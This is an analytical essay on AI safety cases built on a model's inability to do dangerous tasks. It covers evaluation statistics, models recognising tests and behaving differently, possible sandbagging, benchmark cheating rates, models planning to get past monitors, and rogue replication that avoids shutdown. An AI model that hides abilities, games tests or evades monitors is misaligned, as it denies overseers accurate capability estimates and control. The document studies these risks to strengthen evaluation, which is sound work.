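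Goemans and colleagues propose that developers deal with new kinds of attack by monitoring how people use the model after release, revising the safety case if a new risk appears, and taking the model offline in an emergency. They acknowledge that harm could happen faster than the developer can respond, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

### What zero successes can prove

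Suppose a model fails a dangerous task in all *n* of its runs. To find the highest success rate *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence, evaluators solve

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

which gives p ≈ 3/n. After 100 failures, the true rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, someone who tries 100 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Runs, all failures | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries at that rate |
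|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

To show that an attacker's chance of success is at most 5%, evaluators need about 58 times as many runs as the attacker will make. The runs also have to be independent. If 100 runs count as only ten independent ones because they repeat the same ten tasks, the true success rate could be as high as 26%.

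Few evaluators can run a long task thousands of times, but they can learn more by giving the model easier versions of it. Clymer and colleagues define a model's margin of safety as the gap between the hardest version it can do and the dangerous task. If two models never complete a 20-hour attack, one that often completes a 15-hour attack has a much smaller margin than one that fails at anything over an hour.

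### Can a test set an upper limit on ability?

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can set only a lower limit on what a model can do. Success proves that the model can do a task, but after a failure there is no principled way to tell whether a better method would have worked. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the memory flaws of a common type. When other researchers gave it a new scaffold, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

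Taken literally, their claim covers every model, including GPT-2 from 2019. Clymer and colleagues judge that GPT-2 is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and hardly anyone would disagree. Nobody has proved an upper limit on its abilities, but they fall so far short of dangerous that no plausible improvement would close the gap. The dispute matters for models where that gap is small.

Barnett and Thiergart concede that, to assess misuse, evaluators only have to get more out of a model than attackers could, not find its absolute limit. Evaluators can fine-tune the model and use versions without safety training, and attackers can do neither if the developer keeps the weights secure. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations are thorough enough to meet this standard, but accept that evaluations could meet it in principle.

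Given this concession, a developer can still make a narrower claim about attackers with a stated budget over a stated period. For example, it might claim that no criminal group with $100,000 and ordinary paid access could use its model to break into a power company in the next six months. If a skilled team with $1 million and access to the weights tries and fails, that is good evidence for the claim. Goemans and colleagues similarly match the testers' effort to the attacker's. They warn that a state might have a private collection of software flaws to use for fine-tuning, and that evaluators couldn't match it.

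Such limited claims are therefore defensible for misuse by most criminals, less so for misuse by states, and hardly at all for open-weight models, since nobody can limit how much people spend on those models or how long they work on them. The claims are also hard to defend for a model acting alone, because it might use its abilities better than any evaluator can.

### Models that recognise tests

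Even extensive testing won't reveal an ability that the model hides. A model that hides an ability only from evaluators has to recognise when it is being tested, and models increasingly do.

The most recent figures come from a study that OpenAI discussed in December 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar real programming sessions. The models' written reasoning included references to being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

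All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The models seem to have misjudged what the testers wanted rather than deliberately hidden anything. The same could happen in a test of dangerous abilities if a model mistakes a hacking exercise for a test of whether it will refuse. The study matched test cases to real ones only roughly, and it measured behaviour, not ability.

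Anthropic looks for test awareness inside its models as well as in what they write. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, and 36% for Opus 5.5, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that shape a choice. Anthropic doesn't report how much the awareness changed the models' behaviour, or in which direction. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that open-weight models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, recognise tests too.

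A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly reduce cheating. In peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, adding a line that described the environment as part of a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used a single artificial task.

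These results show that models notice tests and sometimes adapt to them, but not that models hide dangerous abilities. METR looked for such hiding in 81 transcripts of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and found none. By the same calculation as before, such hiding could still occur in up to 3.6% of runs. The AI monitor that METR used on most of the transcripts had also missed about a fifth of artificial examples in an earlier test.

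Checks like this depend on a model revealing its intentions in its reasoning. In 2025 experiments, METR found that models trying to get past a monitor nearly always wrote down their plan, but that researchers could train a small model to fool one. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that models will keep writing down such plans and expects the check to fail when it matters most.

Fine-tuning offers some protection because it can bring out an ability even if the model recognises the test. Goemans and colleagues think a model could hardly resist fine-tuning without a sudden jump in ability. But fine-tuning needs good demonstrations, and Barnett and Thiergart note that nobody can demonstrate an undiscovered attack. The premise of sufficient effort is therefore easier to defend for known skills than for new ones.

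### How METR's argument about GPT-5 aged

A wide margin can make up for some of this uncertainty. In August 2025, METR argued that GPT-5, and models developed incrementally from it, were unlikely to pose a threat by speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold or by enabling rogue replication, in which AI systems acquire the resources they need to run independently of people and avoid being shut down. METR estimated GPT-5's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes.

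METR's reasoning also depended on OpenAI's answers to a checklist about GPT-5. An AI review of the model's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose.

METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max updated the argument and quantified the margin. The new model's horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes. METR projected the growth in OpenAI models' horizons, allowed for the company having equally capable models two months before release, and took the pessimistic end of the range, which was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It expected most other reasonable methods to give less than 20 hours, and considered even 20 hours too low for either threat.

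It argued that a tenfold speed-up would require almost complete automation of engineering, because in some areas people take more than a tenth as long to review and correct AI-written code as they would to write it themselves. Rogue replication would require agents to be much more reliable when people are trying to stop them.

The conclusion rested on several assumptions:

- OpenAI had not suppressed the model's abilities or trained it to hide its reasoning. METR relied on the company's word for this.
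- OpenAI had shared any method it knew of that would drastically improve the model's performance.
- No algorithmic breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power would occur within six months.
- Agents would continue to do worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks.

The margin was large enough to allow for measurement errors. Leaving out seven faulty tasks and counting cheating as success raised the model's time horizon to only 5 hours 15 minutes.

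Later models eliminated most of this margin. In May 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, above the worst case it had projected for OpenAI's models. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks in January, and that change alone raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. By June, the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol could range from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how cheating was treated.

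METR still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research. It pointed to other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. This argument is weaker than the one for GPT-5 because it shows that Sol is probably about as dangerous as those models, which is reassuring only if they are safe.

A developer's conclusion that a model is safe can be right even when its evidence is poor. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automating research. METR (2026) agreed but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR was more convinced by its own tests and by the lack of reports after release that the model had automated any key field. Evidence gathered after release comes too late to inform the decision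 to release a model.

METR has since broadened its approach, and only part of it now concerns what models can't do. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes examining a company's internal incidents, whether its agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up its research.

### Acting before anyone proves the danger

Developers have begun to move away from inability arguments, as Clymer and colleagues expected. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though it hadn't established that the model could. OpenAI later took similar precautions over cyber attacks. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicts the same shift away from inability arguments for models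 that could manipulate people.

When the evidence is unclear, whether a developer adds protection depends on its default. Suppose a model fails a dangerous task 100 times. A developer that waits for a success before adding protection would add none, but one that adds protection unless it can rule out the danger would add it, because the model's true success rate could still be 3%.

This second policy may restrict legitimate research on a model that turns out to be harmless. It is still the better policy when the harm would be catastrophic and the safeguards are affordable. However, safety then depends on the safeguards, which need their own tests.

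Barnett and Thiergart go further and want regulators to stop development if a company can't justify the assumptions behind its tests. They say many of those assumptions can't currently be justified, so a strict version of the rule might halt most work on leading models. Whether that counts against the rule depends on how dangerous one thinks those models are.

### Why one weakness is poor protection

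Two models can have the same success rate and very different margins. For example, the model described earlier is good at four steps of a five-step attack and bad at the fifth, while another might be mediocre at all five.

| | One bad step | Five mediocre steps |
|---|---|---|
| Success at each step | 90% at four, 10% at one | 58% at all five |
| Success at the whole attack | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| Success after raising one step to 90% (the bad one, if there is one) | 59% | 10% |

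The model that fails at only one step is much closer to being dangerous, because it can already do the rest of the attack. Fixing that step may not require a new model. A better scaffold was enough for GPT-4 Turbo, and Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a model might learn a missing skill from information in its input.

Developers can check for this by supplying the missing ability, for example with a memory aid, and running the whole attack again. If the model now succeeds, they should prepare safeguards as though the weakness were already gone. They should also ask whether one improvement could fix several weaknesses. For example, a better memory system might fix both problems in an agent that forgets passwords and loses track of machines.

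### Setting an expiry date

An inability argument should expire before the margin is likely to run out. Clymer and colleagues would approve a system for a fixed period and require a new assessment to extend it, as regulators do in other industries. If a model's time horizon is *h*, the danger level is *T* and horizons double every *D* days, the company's next models will reach the danger level after about

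D × log₂(T/h) days.

For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the cautious choice for *h* is 5 hours 50 minutes, the upper end of METR's confidence interval. With *T* at 20 hours, which METR still considered below the danger level, and a doubling time of 89 days, the margin lasts about 158 days. Using the central estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes gives 257 days. If a new evaluation takes one month and installing safeguards takes two, subtracting those three months from the 158 days means the argument should expire after a little over two months.

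A date works when progress is steady, but some changes are sudden, so developers should also list events that require an immediate retest, with at least one for each premise.

| Premise | Reasons to retest |
|---|---|
| The harm requires the ability | Someone finds a route to the harm that doesn't need it |
| The test measures the ability | An audit finds faulty tasks, or the model does better in real use than in the test |
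| The evaluators tried hard enough | A new scaffold or training method greatly improves a similar model, or transcripts suggest that the model held back |
| The model failed by a wide margin | It completes the dangerous task once, or passes a preset score on easier versions |
| Nothing will soon change the result | The developer adds tools, lasting memory or fine-tuning access, or someone steals the weights |

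The developer should set the numbers before it knows which result would be convenient. Until the retest is complete, it should treat the model as possibly dangerous.

Clymer and colleagues recommend that outside auditors monitor whether the argument still holds and withdraw approval if it doesn't. They also want independent experts to present a "risk case" alongside the developer's safety case, so that someone looks for what the developer missed.

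Withdrawing approval does little once an open-weight model is public, because people can keep using their copies. A developer that plans to release the weights therefore needs the model to fail the test by a margin large enough to cover years of better scaffolds and further training by anyone.
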